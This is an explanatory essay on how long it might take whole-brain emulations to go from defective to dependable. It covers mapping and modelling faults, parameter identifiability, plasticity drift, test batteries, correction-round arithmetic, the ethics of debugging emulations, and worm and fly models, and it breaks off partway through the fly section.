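# How long the move from defective to dependable whole-brain emulation might take, and what sets its pace

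## What separates a defective emulation from a dependable one

Whole-brain emulation, informally "uploading", is the proposed copying of a brain into software that behaves as the brain did, and for the same internal reasons. Nobody has yet done it for a human. The first human emulations that run at all will probably run badly. An emulated person might lack years of memories, be unable to form new ones, or fall into something like a permanent seizure. Fewer people have tried to estimate how long it would take to go from defective emulations like these to dependable ones than to predict when the first will appear. Any estimate of that time depends on what counts as an emulation and what would make one good enough.

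### What goes into an emulation

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When the combined effect of incoming signals is strong enough, a neuron sends a spike along a thin fibre called the axon. The spike ends at synapses, junctions where the neuron releases chemicals that make the next cell more likely or less likely to fire. Synapses strengthen and weaken with use, and whole connections grow and disappear. The brain learns and remembers through these changes, which are called plasticity. Other chemicals called neuromodulators, such as dopamine, change how large groups of neurons respond.

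In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, a physician who led a recent survey of the field, divides emulation into recording the brain's activity, mapping its wiring and building the model. Recording requires a living brain. Researchers can implant electrodes, which usually pick up at most about a thousand neurons at a time. Or they can engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active, and film the glow through a microscope.

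Mapping requires a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which the field calls proofreading. The resulting map of the neurons and their connections is called a connectome. Electron microscopes show shapes well but chemistry poorly, so the map leaves out much of what sets the strength of a synapse. One researcher at MIT's McGovern Institute concludes that a wiring diagram alone holds too little information to simulate a brain, and wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

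The model represents each neuron as a set of equations with adjustable numbers, such as how fast the cell recovers after firing. Even a single digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of these numbers. Modellers tune them until the digital neurons behave like the recorded ones. This will be especially hard for a human brain, because nobody can record more than a tiny part of it cell by cell, so modellers will have to infer most of the numbers from its structure.

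Faults can enter at each stage. An error in the map may omit a connection that held part of a memory. A badly tuned parameter can silence a circuit or make it fire uncontrollably, and a model with no rule for plasticity will run but never learn. A defective emulation is one that runs on real brain data but has serious faults of this kind.

### Emulation and simulation

The usual dividing line comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. They borrowed the term "emulation" from computing, where an emulator reproduces the low-level operations of one machine on another. In their usage, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal chain of cause and effect behind those results, at some chosen level of description.

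They also sketch a formal version. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, I its input and O its output, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)). The model has its own state X, update rule F and output rule G. It simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F = f when each state of the model is paired with exactly one state of the brain.

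Read literally, this standard is too strict for brains. Even a network of three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that tiny initial differences grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. Even an excellent copy would therefore drift away from its original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors must be smaller than the noise already present in the brain, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original might have done. Fidelity, the closeness of the match in neural activity and behaviour, then means staying within a range. An emulated chess player need not choose the same move as the original on a given afternoon, but should play at about the same strength and in a recognisable style. A tester who sees the two diverge must work out whether noise or a fault is the cause.

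Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can convincingly imitate the diarist's style and repeat their opinions. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation would find the memory trace or report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so many different brains could have produced the same pages. Fluent conversation is therefore weak evidence of an emulation, since a simulation can produce it too.

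### How much of the brain a model contains

Real models fall between the two extremes, and Zanichelli and colleagues grade them on two sets of scales, one for what an observer could see from outside and one for what happens inside the model. The main scales are listed below.

| Dimension | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | None | Simple responses to stimuli | Feedback between neural systems | Complex behaviour |
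| Character | None | Basic traits | Scattered traits | Full personality |
| Learning horizon | None | Seconds | Days | Years |
| Wiring | Random or invented | Simple statistical rules | Detailed statistics or a partial map | Complete, verified connectome |
| Cell types | One | Excitatory and inhibitory | Some subclasses | Diverse, perhaps with non-neuronal cells |
| Plasticity | None | Short-term only | More extensive changes | Growth and pruning of connections |
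| Neuromodulation | None | One system | Several systems | Interacting systems with feedback |

The criteria also cover whether a model can handle situations unlike those in its data, what share of the neurons it includes, how detailed each neuron is, and how finely it divides time.

The internal scales are used to derive a threshold called the "minimal brain emulation". *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the later web edition by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), lists what a model needs to meet it: nearly all the neurons, an accurate synapse-level connectome, a diversity of cell types, neurons at least as detailed as "point neurons" (which treat the cell as a single unit without branches), and a time step short enough to capture spikes. The list does not include plasticity, neuromodulation or any behaviour. The preprint counted a model as "whole brain" if it had 90% of the neurons.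 The web edition raised this to 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume, though a human emulation could still qualify with more than four billion neurons missing.

The threshold separates emulations from simulations, and the preprint states that crossing it is not evidence that a model is faithful. Faithfulness is measured separately, by how closely the model's predictions agree with a biological reference. A model could meet every item on the list and still produce only noise. The threshold is therefore a reasonable mark for where defective emulations begin, but it doesn't help identify when an emulation has become dependable.

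*A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* sets a stricter standard for what Schons calls a biologically faithful emulation, adding full growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulators, neurons with several compartments and a virtual body. The difference between the two lists matters most for learning. A 2026 forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, notes that most demonstrations and feasibility studies leave out plasticity. The post calls the result a frozen emulation, which might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form a memory.

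Adding plasticity with slightly wrong learning rules would be a subtler danger. The post argues that the emulation would probably remain coherent but drift into a recognisable yet altered person, with different moods and habits of learning. The evidence is indirect: antidepressants, sedatives and small genetic differences all change how people learn or feel, whereas patients who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. Drugs act on a brain that can compensate for them, so the comparison cannot show how far or how soon an emulation with faulty rules would drift. It is still a reason to expect that a short test would miss some serious faults.

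### The level of detail

All these scales depend on the choice of the smallest thing that the model represents. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail. The top levels represent whole functional modules and brain regions. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons, level 5 adds ion channels and electrical currents within the cell, and level 6 adds concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. The levels below that add proteins, single molecules and finally quantum interactions. Modelling at a coarser level takes much less computing power but more understanding, because the modeller has to know what can safely be left out.

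An emulation can safely leave out small-scale detail only where there is scale separation, meaning that small-scale events affect the large scale only through a few summary quantities. Computers have this property, since one can predict what a program will do without following the electrons, but turbulent fluids do not. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has it at some level coarse enough to compute, and accept that emulation would be infeasible if it did not. In an informal poll of the small group of enthusiasts and specialists at their 2007 workshop, most placed the necessary level between 4 and 6. Two thought that the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, and that later ones could use the coarser level 4 or 5 once people understood the basics. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still called the question of which details are necessary unresolved.

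Randal Koene, who took part in that workshop, criticized its report in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview by the AI research institute MIRI. He complained that the report dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data and did not tackle system identification, the problem of working out an unknown system's rules from its inputs and outputs. For Koene, that problem immediately raises the question of what a satisfactory emulation would be.

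The choice of level of detail affects what kind of repair a defective emulation needs. If the level is right but the data are poor, better proofreading and tuning will help. If the level is too coarse, some faults will remain after any amount of correction, and the builders may have to scan new brains for information they never collected.

### Generic, distorted and person-specific

Sandberg and Bostrom list their criteria of success from least to most ambitious. A "functional" brain emulation shows a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness. A "species generic" one shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as humans do. An "individual" one resembles the brain it came from more than it resembles any other, and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. The resemblance requirement is easy to meet, since even someone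 with severe amnesia is more like their former self than like a neighbour. Passing the "individual" test therefore depends almost entirely on keeping the memories and skills.

Bostrom later divided human emulations into three grades in his book *Superintelligence*, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online study guide. A high-fidelity emulation keeps the original person's knowledge, skills and values. A distorted one can do most of the same intellectual work but has some alien dispositions. A generic one is humanlike but isn't a copy of anybody. Rather like an infant, it lacks an adult's memories but can acquire them.

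These categories describe two separate things, whose mind is emulated and how well the emulation works, so "generic" is not the lowest grade. A generic emulation can be distorted or sound, and so can a person-specific one, which might have all the right memories and the wrong temperament. Missing data is also harder to replace in a person-specific emulation. Builders of a generic emulation can pool data from many brains and fill a gap in one scan from another, but builders of a person-specific one have a single brain to work from, and they cannot rescan it because scanning at this resolution destroys the tissue.

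### Dependable for whom

A dependable emulation passes agreed tests of fidelity, keeps passing them over long runs, and is made by a method that also works on new brains. The right tests depend on what the emulation is for.

Schons proposes using emulations to test psychiatric drugs in software before giving them to patients. An emulation used this way probably doesn't need anybody's childhood memories, and a few minutes of activity might be enough for many experiments. But its internal causes have to be right, because the experiments intervene on them to see what follows. A distorted emulation that talked sensibly through the wrong mechanisms would be worse than useless for this purpose.

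An employer could be far more tolerant on this point. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a "social role-fit" emulation, which can perform all the tasks of some normally human job. If it does the work well, odd internal dynamics or a missing decade of autobiographical memory hardly matter. But an employer could not accept an emulation that fails to learn a new procedure or becomes erratic in its third month.

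For someone who hopes to survive as an emulation, the decade of autobiography matters a great deal, and so does a slow drift of character that an employer might never notice. Schons says it is entirely unclear how accurate an emulation must be to preserve a person's identity, and some of the uncertainty is philosophical. Sandberg and Bostrom's most demanding criterion is that the original person could rationally care about the emulation's future as their own, but they set it aside as poorly understood and hard to turn into a test. Tests can show whether memories, skills and character have carried over, but not whether the emulation is the same person.

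These demands overlap but cannot be ranked from easiest to hardest, so the same technology could be dependable for one user years before it is dependable for another.

### When the transition starts and ends

The transition is the time between the first defective human emulation and the first dependable one. It has not begun, although human-scale models already exist. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. Schons explains that they inferred its wiring from an MRI scan about a million times coarser than the width of a cell, and gave each neuron some 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Without an accurate connectome, the model does not meet the minimum for an emulation, so it is a simulation. The transition will begin when a model with the measured wiring of nearly a whole human brain first runs,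 however badly.

The transition from defective to dependable emulation ends when all three conditions for dependability hold at once. A good test result on one day would not be enough, because faulty learning rules may take weeks or years to show. Nor would one excellent emulation, since its quality might be due to an unusually well-preserved brain. The transition also has several end points, because what counts as dependable varies with the use. For example, the end point for person-specific emulations that keep a life's memories may come much later than the one for generic emulations used as laboratory instruments.

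The interval could also be very short. According to the reading group's guide, Bostrom argued that the order in which scanning, computing and modelling mature affects how much warning the world would get. If good scans and fast computers were already available and only the neuron models were wrong, one last correction might turn a system in constant seizure into a coherent mind. Even its builders might not know beforehand how many faults remained.

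We can't infer how long the transition will take from a forecast of when the first human emulation will arrive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* quotes Schons, who puts that arrival in the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years, on condition that emulations of small brains succeed first. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first defective human emulation runs in 2048 and its builders need six years to make it dependable. If it arrived fifty years later, in 2098, and needed the same repairs, the dependable emulation would come in 2104, and the transition would still last six years. The fifty years reflect uncertainty about the starting date, and someone who knew that date to the month might still have no idea whether the repairs would take two years or eighty.

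If the first, defective emulations arrive late, there could be better tools by then for correcting their faults, which would shorten the transition to dependable ones. But a late arrival could also be a sign that plasticity is very hard to model, which would slow the repairs.

Forecasts also differ in which event they date. Muir (2026) writes in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an article for the Allen Institute, that human brain emulation might happen "in our lifetime", which could refer to either end of the transition. In his essay, Schons looks forward to an emulation in a virtual body that behaves indistinguishably from a living brain, which sounds like a dependable one. The forum post interprets his date as referring to a frozen, generic emulation, which would come near the start of the transition. If he means the dependable emulation, the transition would be over or nearly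 over by that date, whereas under the forum post's interpretation it would have only just begun.

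## How defects would be found and removed

The builders of a defective emulation would notice a symptom before they knew its cause. An emulated woman who cannot remember her wedding may have lost the synapses that held the memory, or she may still have them but be unable to recall it because another part of her brain is firing too weakly. To find the cause, the builders would compare the emulation with recordings and behaviour from real brains and trace the mismatch to the stage that produced it. They would then collect better data or change the model, and run the emulation again. Zanichelli and colleagues describe this as a self-correcting loop, since each mismatch shows what to measure next. The length of the transition depends on how many rounds are needed and how long each takes.

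### Faults in the map and the simulation

The first faults come from the tissue. A torn or missing slice leaves a gap in every neuron that ran through it. Zanichelli and colleagues name slight misalignment between neighbouring images as a dominant cause of errors in the tracing that follows.

Tracing software makes two main kinds of mistake. In a split error, it breaks one neuron into pieces, and the emulated cell loses every connection on the severed parts. In a merge error, it joins different neurons into one, so signals leak between circuits that were separate in the brain. Even very rare mistakes add up over long fibres. An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart. If the software randomly lost track of an axon once in 50,000 images on average, it would follow only about 37% of such axons from end to end. It would break a ten-centimetre axon about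 a hundred times.

The software can also trace a neuron correctly but miss some of its synapses. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) cites the connectome of a fruit fly larva, where manual proofreading suggested that synapses had been missed. Such omissions could show up in an emulation as retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before the scan. How much memory a given error rate would destroy depends on where the errors fall and how robustly the brain stores information.

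Other faults come from values the builders must add to the map. According to *Connectomes*, a 2026 overview of the field, modellers predict each neuron's transmitter chemical and infer from it whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. They estimate a connection's strength from its number of synapses, using an assumed conversion. A wrong prediction could turn an inhibitory cell into an excitatory one, and enough of these errors would probably show up as runaway activity.

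Running the model adds faults of its own. A computer advances an emulation in small time steps, and if the steps are too long, neurons that should fire at slightly different moments begin to fire in unison. Real brains synchronise too, for instance during seizures, so a tester could easily blame the wiring. Linssen and Koene note that this false synchrony gradually disappears as the time step shrinks. Builders can therefore check for it by halving the time step, which roughly doubles the computation, and seeing whether the synchrony weakens. They can check for rounding errors in the same way, by storing each number with more digits. Fixing such faults requires no new brain data, so they should be among the quickest to remove.

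### Why a good fit can hide a fault

Wrong parameters are harder to catch, because a model can have them and still match every recording. Suppose neuron A drives neuron B, and B's response equals the strength of the synapse multiplied by B's excitability. A strength of 2 and an excitability of 3 give a response of 6, but so do 3 and 2, or 1 and 6. Observation alone cannot distinguish these combinations. Injecting a known current directly into B bypasses the synapse and measures B's excitability alone. Dividing B's response to A by that excitability then gives the strength of the synapse.

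Whole circuits have the same ambiguity. If two brain regions always become active together, the first may drive the second, or each may drive the other. If an experimenter silences the second region and the first does not change, the second was not driving it. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that passive recordings often cannot determine a model's parameters even when the connectome is known, because the feedback loops in a brain leave many settings consistent with the same activity. Disturbing chosen neurons pushes the circuit into states that would not arise naturally, where those settings produce different activity. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) describes the same effect in neurons that behave alike in isolation but can respond very differently to an identical disturbance. The paper treats this as a problem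 for controlling a network, but the different responses are useful for finding faults.

Recent models of fruit fly circuits, which combine a measured connectome with fitted parameters, show that wiring alone leaves much of how a circuit works undetermined. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, examined fifty versions of one model of the fly's motion vision. All had the same wiring and had learned the same task, but training had set their 734 free parameters differently. Dhawan searched each version for a small set of cell types that could reproduce the normal tuning of its motion-detecting cells, and found one in only 25 of them. Dhawan also tested the versions with a stationary pattern of brightness gradients that makes real flies turn. For each of the pattern's two orientations, three of the fifty versions responded as the fly does, but none did so for both.

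Tuning can also hide a fault that better data would expose. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) built a model of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells, and had it learn sixty odours in sequence. Liu varied seven unmeasured quantities across 200 settings and compared the real wiring with a version that shuffled the identities of the cells. The real wiring remembered better by 0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy, when the settings were chosen for good performance, but worse by the same amount when they were restricted to those compatible with brain imaging. The decisive quantity was the share of active cells that belong to one subtype. Imaging puts it at about 44%, and at that value the model with the real wiring failed to learn at all. Flies do learn, so Liu attributes the failure to the model rather than the wiring. Testers of an emulation would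 therefore have to check both how well it performs and whether its parameters match independent measurements.

Small errors in the map can also matter a great deal. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, studied the circuit of some 400 neurons that tracks which way a fly is facing. Changing only the synapse-detection software altered one fly's wiring map about 80% as much as the smallest difference between two flies. Networks trained on the real wiring held a heading to within two degrees, but a 1% change in all their connection strengths raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees.

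They then trained sturdier networks, with added noise, and moved them onto other versions of the wiring. When the versions differed only in how they filtered out weak connections, adjusting about thirty numbers cut the typical error from 45 degrees to 8. When they came from different synapse detectors, the same adjustment cut it only from 83 degrees to 61, where random guessing would give 90. Retuning could make up for small errors in the wiring map but not large ones. These networks are probably more fragile than brains, since a living fly's compass drifts only gradually in darkness. Still, if retuning stopped helping, builders would have reason to suspect the map.

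Stimulating neurons one by one would resolve much of this ambiguity in a small animal. At one neuron per second, a fruit fly's 140,000 neurons would take about 39 hours, a mouse's 70 million more than two years, and a human brain about 2,700 years. *Optimal photostimulation selection for iterative activity maps* (2026) therefore offers a method for choosing which neuron or group to stimulate next, and Dhawan cites earlier work in which recordings from a few well-chosen neurons were enough to determine a network's activity. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) proves conditions under which stimulation data identify the hidden dynamics. Its models also predicted how macaque and human brains would respond at sites that nobody had stimulated. For such predictions, however, the guarantee covers only the range of inputs seen in the experiments,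 and an emulation that has gone wrong may well fall outside that range.

The most precise of these methods also require genetically altered neurons and a living brain. For human emulations, builders would have to study animals to learn the rules by which a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then apply those rules to human scans. If the rules were slightly wrong for human neurons, the same mistake would recur throughout the emulated brain.

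### Faults of learning

Plasticity will probably be the hardest part to get right. A scan shows the brain at a single moment, so it can't show how the brain changes as it learns. Zanichelli and colleagues report that scientists cannot yet reliably track the physical changes in neurons during learning. Modellers therefore have to guess the rules that govern those changes and observe their effects.

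The simplest rule strengthens a synapse whenever the neurons on both sides are active together. Unless modellers add a stabilising mechanism, stronger synapses cause more activity, which strengthens them further. A more refined rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens it if the order is reversed. The basic form of this rule cannot account for the effects of rapid bursts of spikes, so modellers have proposed versions based on groups of several spikes or on the flow of calcium into the cell. All of these rules might look equally good over a few minutes.

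They would diverge over days. Suppose a slightly wrong rule makes connections grow 0.1% too strong each day. After ten days they would be 1% too strong, the size of change that upset the fly-compass networks, and after a year they would be 44% too strong. Real brains have mechanisms that counteract such growth, and a good emulation would need them too. If those were also slightly wrong, the emulation's character could drift slowly, as already described, with no obvious moment when anything broke.

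Testers would also have little to compare the emulation with. In every species, the recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed are at least a hundred times shorter than the animal's life. People also change over time, with or without defects. Linssen and Koene expect that being uploaded would itself alter a person's desires, goals and personality, so they suggest giving the first tests immediately after the upload. This would help to separate the effects of the new hardware from those of the new life. Only later tests could reveal a slow drift, and by then the emulation would have had experiences that the original never had. One way to tell drift from ordinary change might be to run emulations of several people and look for shifts that they all share.

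### What the tests would measure

Linssen and Koene give the fullest account of how to test an emulation. Both work at the Carboncopies Foundation for Substrate-Independent Minds, and they take it as an axiom that emulation will succeed. They have not tried their proposed tests on any model. The tests compare the emulation's profile of scores with the original person's, so a higher score is not necessarily better. If the original had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too.

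One group of tests covers network activity. The testers would measure how often neurons fire, how the intervals between spikes vary, which cells fire together and whether particular sequences of spikes recur. They would also stimulate the network and measure how complex its response is. There is no simple way to compare two systems with so many interacting parts, so the testers would combine these measures into an overall score.

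A second group of tests comes from clinical psychology. The N-back task tests working memory by showing a person a series of letters and asking them to respond whenever one matches the letter shown a set number of steps earlier. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how quickly someone notices that the sorting rules have changed. Others cover planning, language, maze navigation and use of the hands. Some tests require several abilities at once. For example, adding up a series of spoken numbers takes hearing, attention, memory and arithmetic. A low score could come from a defect in any of these, so testers would need simpler tests to narrow down the cause.

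For a person-specific emulation, Linssen and Koene add tests of the person's professional skills and questions about particular memories. The person would have to provide many of the answers before the scan, because nobody can test for a memory that no one else shared and that the person never mentioned.

Many of these tests have been in use for decades, but there is no agreed set for emulations. Linssen and Koene say it is unclear which tests are indispensable, which overlap and what is missing. Scientists generally cannot tell what patterns of spikes mean. It is also unclear how closely scores must match. Standards change too. Psychologists only fairly recently developed recommendations for testing people whose culture differs from that of the group used to set the norms. Linssen and Koene expect consensus to come gradually, through research and public debate, but they expect some disagreement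 to remain because people trust different sources.

They call even a comprehensive battery of tests "necessary, but not sufficient". Passing shows only that the emulation matches the original brain on what the testers thought to check, and the fly models show that a system can perform well for the wrong reasons. Tests can also become less informative with use. If builders adjust an emulation until it passes a known battery, its score will rise even where the adjustments have only covered up a fault, as in Liu's mushroom body. Keeping some tests secret from the builders until the end would help.

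Once a test has failed, an emulation is in some ways easier to diagnose than a patient. Its builders can read the activity of every neuron and restore an earlier state. Linssen and Koene point out that the builders could also replace all the neurons of one type in one region with another variant from a library. If the swap cured the woman's amnesia, her synapses were probably intact and the original neuron model was at fault.

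### Which steps resist hurrying

Retuning a model can be as fast as the available computers allow, but collecting new data takes longer. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that about twenty of today's fastest electron microscopes would need four years to image a mouse brain at a resolution of ten nanometres. A human brain has roughly 2,400 times the volume, so imaging it in the same time would take about 48,000 microscopes. More or faster microscopes would shorten this step, so its pace depends on money and engineering.

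Once a brain has been scanned, no amount of money will let the builders test its living cells, for example to learn how its neurons responded to dopamine. They may still be able to re-examine its structure, depending on the microscopy method. Some methods mill away or discard each layer after imaging it. In array tomography, technicians keep the slices on a wafer or tape, and can stain them again and re-image a region of interest. For an emulation of a specific person, this could let the builders fill a gap with data from that person's brain instead of guessing.

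Finding faults in learning or ageing requires long runs, which a fast emulation could shorten. With enough computing power, an emulation running a hundred times faster than real time would live through a year in under four days. Its virtual world would have to run equally fast, and a conversation with a human tester would feel intolerably slow to it. Early emulations might instead run slower than a brain, and at a tenth of normal speed a year of experience would take ten years. Faster emulation would not speed up the collection of reference data on long-term plasticity, because biologists would still have to watch neurons in living animals for a year to learn how they change over that time.

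### How many rounds it might take

The time needed to correct an emulation can be written as a simple product. If each round removes a share *p* of the remaining error, reducing the error by a factor *R* takes

n = ln *R* / −ln(1 − *p*)

rounds, and the total time is *n* multiplied by the length of a round. What follows is illustrative arithmetic, since nobody has measured either quantity for a human emulation, and the thousandfold target is arbitrary. If each round halves the error, ten rounds reduce it by a factor of 1,024. That takes 30 years at three years a round, 100 years at ten years a round, and under two years at two months a round.

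| Error removed per round | Rounds for a thousandfold reduction | At two months a round | At three years a round | At ten years a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 6 months | 9 years | 30 years |
| 50% | 10 | 1 year 8 months | 30 years | 100 years |
| 20% | 31 | 5 years 2 months | 93 years | 310 years |
| 10% | 66 | 11 years | 198 years | 660 years |

The same method gives estimates ranging from six months to more than six centuries, so it cannot serve as a forecast, but it does show what a forecaster would need to know.

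Its first doubtful assumption is that gains stay constant. Builders will probably fix the obvious faults first, so later rounds may remove a smaller share of the remaining error. If the first round removed 50%, the second 45%, the third 40.5%, and so on, with each share nine-tenths of the one before, the total reduction would level off at about 360-fold and never reach a thousandfold. But better tools could make later rounds more productive than earlier ones.

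Hidden faults would be worse, because the builders would not know about them. If the tests cannot detect 1% of the original error, ten rounds of halving the detectable part would reduce it about 1,000-fold, and the builders would announce success even though the total error had fallen only about 90-fold. A slow drift in character could be among the undetected faults.

The assumption that error is a single quantity that falls smoothly is also questionable. The fly-compass networks went from accurate to useless with a change of one or two per cent, so an emulation might seem no better for nine rounds and recover in the tenth. Correcting one circuit could also temporarily raise the error by upsetting another that had been tuned to compensate for the fault.

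Rounds could also vary in length. If eight of the ten took two months of retuning each, and the other two each needed a new scan taking three years, the total would be seven years and four months. Several teams could also work on different faults at once. The length of the transition therefore depends largely on how many faults need new brain data. It could be short if few do, even while scanning remains slow, but decades become plausible if many do.

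### Whether the test subject can suffer

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considers the possibility that an emulation being debugged could suffer. He regards the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with that of real ones. According to BioEdge's summary of his position, developers should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. An article carried by MacSurfer includes damaged or disabled emulations among the ethical issues he raises.

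If the rule applies to people, a human emulation in constant pain or confusion would resemble a patient with a brain injury. Its builders might owe it relief and repair, and might have no right to delete it when a better version was ready. Engineers would ordinarily run thousands of variants, provoke faults on purpose and leave a doubtful version running for a simulated year. Such trial and error would be much harder to justify, because each of these steps could mean creating people in order to harm them. Linssen and Koene also want clear legal liability for defects that arise during the upload, and suggest that an operator could be culpable for damage caused by running someone for a long time at too low a fidelity.

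The tests cannot settle whether these precautions are needed, because there is no agreement on which capacities give a being moral status. People who doubt that software can be conscious will think the precautions a waste of time, and taking them needlessly would delay the work. Wrongly omitting them would be worse, because an emulation is easy to copy and the mistake could cause suffering on a large scale.

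Faults could be found in animals first. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* predicts that scientists will emulate animals before they attempt a human in any case. Most errors of scanning, timing and basic plasticity should appear in a mouse, so human emulations would start with fewer. But Sandberg's rule also protects emulated mice, and Gizmodo reports him as saying that accurate virtual animals will probably first require experiments on real ones. A mouse also cannot describe its past or say that it no longer feels like itself, so some faults of autobiographical memory and character would first appear in a human.

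Builders could also pause an emulation at the first sign of distress. A paused emulation has no experiences and does not age, so it can wait until someone knows how to repair it. This is a better option than medicine can offer most patients, and it would make short experiments easier to defend. Pausing works only if the builders can recognise distress in a mind that may be unable to speak, and they would have to run the emulation for a while before they could see anything. It is least useful against slow faults of learning, which appear only if the emulation keeps running.

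Consent is the third possibility. A volunteer could agree before the scan to be woken in a damaged state, and could set conditions for stopping. But the emulation would bear the consequences, and it might disagree with the volunteer's decision. Linssen and Koene imagine a suffering emulation asking its operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups, but one with severe language or memory faults could not make the request. Somebody would have to speak for it, as relatives do for patients who cannot speak for themselves. For a generic emulation, there may be no single person who could have consented.

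Such safeguards would prolong the transition proportionally more if the rest of the loop were fast. Suppose ethical review and monitoring added one year to every round. Ten rounds of ten years would take 110 years instead of 100, an increase of only 10%. Ten rounds of two months would take eleven years and eight months instead of twenty months, and the safeguards would account for most of that time.

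## How quickly models of small brains have become more faithful

No one has emulated a human brain, so the only record of fidelity improving over time comes from models of animal brains. Most of the work has been on the roundworm *C. elegans*, the fruit fly, the larval zebrafish and the mouse, whose nervous systems range from about 300 neurons to more than 70 million. The models differ so much in what they include and how their builders tested them that we can learn little by comparing scores across species.

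### The worm

White and colleagues published the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, in 1986 after 15 years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and could not handle the job, so they traced the neurons in coloured pen on printed micrographs, as Zanichelli and colleagues recount. The map combines data from five worms and shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Later teams mapped about ten more worms and found that up to 40 or 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

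OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, built a simulated worm that crawls, but its body sends no sensory signals back to the neurons that drive it. BAAIWorm added this feedback in 2024. It has 136 realistically shaped neurons with 14 types of ion channel, in a body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. Its builders checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings from living cells, then tuned the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings of the worm's brain.

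They scored the model by comparing how closely the activity of pairs of neurons was correlated in the model and in the animal. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical correlation was off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. They had tuned the model to reproduce recorded activity, so this error measures fit and is weaker evidence that the model would predict anything new. BAAIWorm omits more than half of the worm's neurons. It also lacks neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act on cells with no synapse between them, and simulates only one behaviour.

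In 2024, another group trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. For the type of network that improved fastest, doubling the data cut the error by a factor of 1.57. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, at that rate, predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. These networks are simulations rather than emulations, but they provide a rare measurement of how error falls with more data.

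Forty years with a map of the worm's 300 neurons have not produced a dependable emulation of the worm, and critics often cite this as a sign that there is little hope for a brain with 86 billion. Schons replies that modellers have mainly lacked data on what the neurons do, rather than a map. The best recordings cover about half of the neurons for a few minutes at a time. Recording is hard because a crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second and twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. Researchers did not use light to control the worm's neurons until 2005.

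The worm is also hard to model. Few of its neurons seem to fire spikes; many use graded voltages instead. In 2023 a team stimulated neurons in the worm's head one by one and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested, partly because neuropeptides carried some of them.

The other reason is a shortage of staff. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulating the brain of any species. No single worm laboratory has all the necessary skills, and the data are scattered in incompatible formats. Stephen Larson, who long led OpenWorm, said in 2021 that the field needed a dedicated institute. In 2023 another group proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm turns its inputs into outputs. This would take thousands of hours of experiments, and the group has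 not published a budget.

The reply convincingly explains the delay, since the forty years contained far less than forty years of concentrated effort. It is less reassuring about humans, because the missing recordings that held back worm models will be much harder to get from a human brain, where nobody can stimulate the neurons one by one. But the objection also concerns a different interval from the move from defective to dependable emulation. No worm model yet includes nearly all the neurons with measured wiring and realistic activity, so forty years have passed without producing a first emulation that anyone could begin to repair.

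### What the fruit fly's 91% measures

Models of the fly brain have progressed much faster. In 2024, researchers completed the connectome of a female fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), published the same month, presented a working model of 127,400 of them. All the model's neurons follow the same simple rule. Incoming spikes push a neuron's voltage up or down in proportion to the number of synapses, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level, and the neuron fires if the voltage crosses a threshold. The team took nearly all the parameter values from earlier work and left only one to adjust, the strength per synapse.

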